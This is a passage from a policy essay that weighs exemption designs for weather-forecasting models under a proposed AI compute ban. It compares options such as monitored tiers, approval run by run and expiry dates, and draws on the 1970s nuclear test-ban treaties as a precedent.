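| No exemption, with the ban set above current weather models | Misuse of an exemption, since none exists | Cheating on the cap itself | The largest AERIS model on its full schedule, and later models of that size |
| Monitored tier below the ban | Hidden text and false labels in runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Small fine-tuning runs | Inspectors, delays and disclosure of code and data |
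| Approval run by run above the ban | False labels and gradual widening | Reuse of weights and chips | Slow decisions, and vetoes for unrelated political reasons |
| Higher ceiling for weather only, such as 10²⁵ FLOP | Cheating on an unlimited scale | A 10% text share as large as the ban; false labels | A legal definition of weather that people will contest |
| List of permitted data and outputs | Mixed runs and wider scope | False records; reuse of chips | Frequent updates, and access to unpublished observations |
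| Expiry date | Permanent loopholes as methods improve | Cheating before the date | Uncertainty for projects that take years |

Having no exemption has the fewest drawbacks today, because the estimated training compute of all five main models is at least thirty times below the ban threshold. But if regulators lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, a weather run that was legal one year might be illegal a few years later. MIRI concedes that a threshold set too low would leave "a huge amount of value on the table". A government that chose this option would have to reconsider weather models whenever it lowered the threshold.

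The monitored tier fits the runs that forecasters are planning. A presumption of approval for weather models would help, with inspectors rerunning random training steps to check for text in the training data. Inspectors would then concentrate on a handful of runs a year.

Used alone, a higher ceiling for the whole class is the weakest of the designs, and nuclear arms control offers a precedent against it. Scher and colleagues model their numerical limits partly on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union also wanted to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. In 1976 they signed a separate treaty that set the same limit for each of these explosions, because a larger one could have served as a weapons test.

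Run-by-run approval and a list of permitted data would work better together than separately for a weather run above the ban. Inspectors need the list to know what to look for, and the list is of little use unless someone checks the training record against it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises the possibility that customers could prove they had used or avoided particular datasets without showing the data, which would suit weather services with confidential observations. This would need secure hardware that isn't yet in general use. Until then, a weather service would have to open its files to inspectors or stay below 10²⁴ FLOP.

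Approvals should also lapse if the project changes. The Commission already has a similar rule. A developer who has persuaded it that a large model poses no systemic risk must notify it again if the facts change substantially. For a weather model, adding text to the training data or sharing the weights with a company that builds chatbots would be a substantial change.

An expiry date matters because the Executive Council in the MIRI draft acts only by consensus. If the exemption were permanent, a government whose laboratories benefited from it could block its withdrawal. If it expired after, say, two years, that government would need its rival's agreement to renew it.
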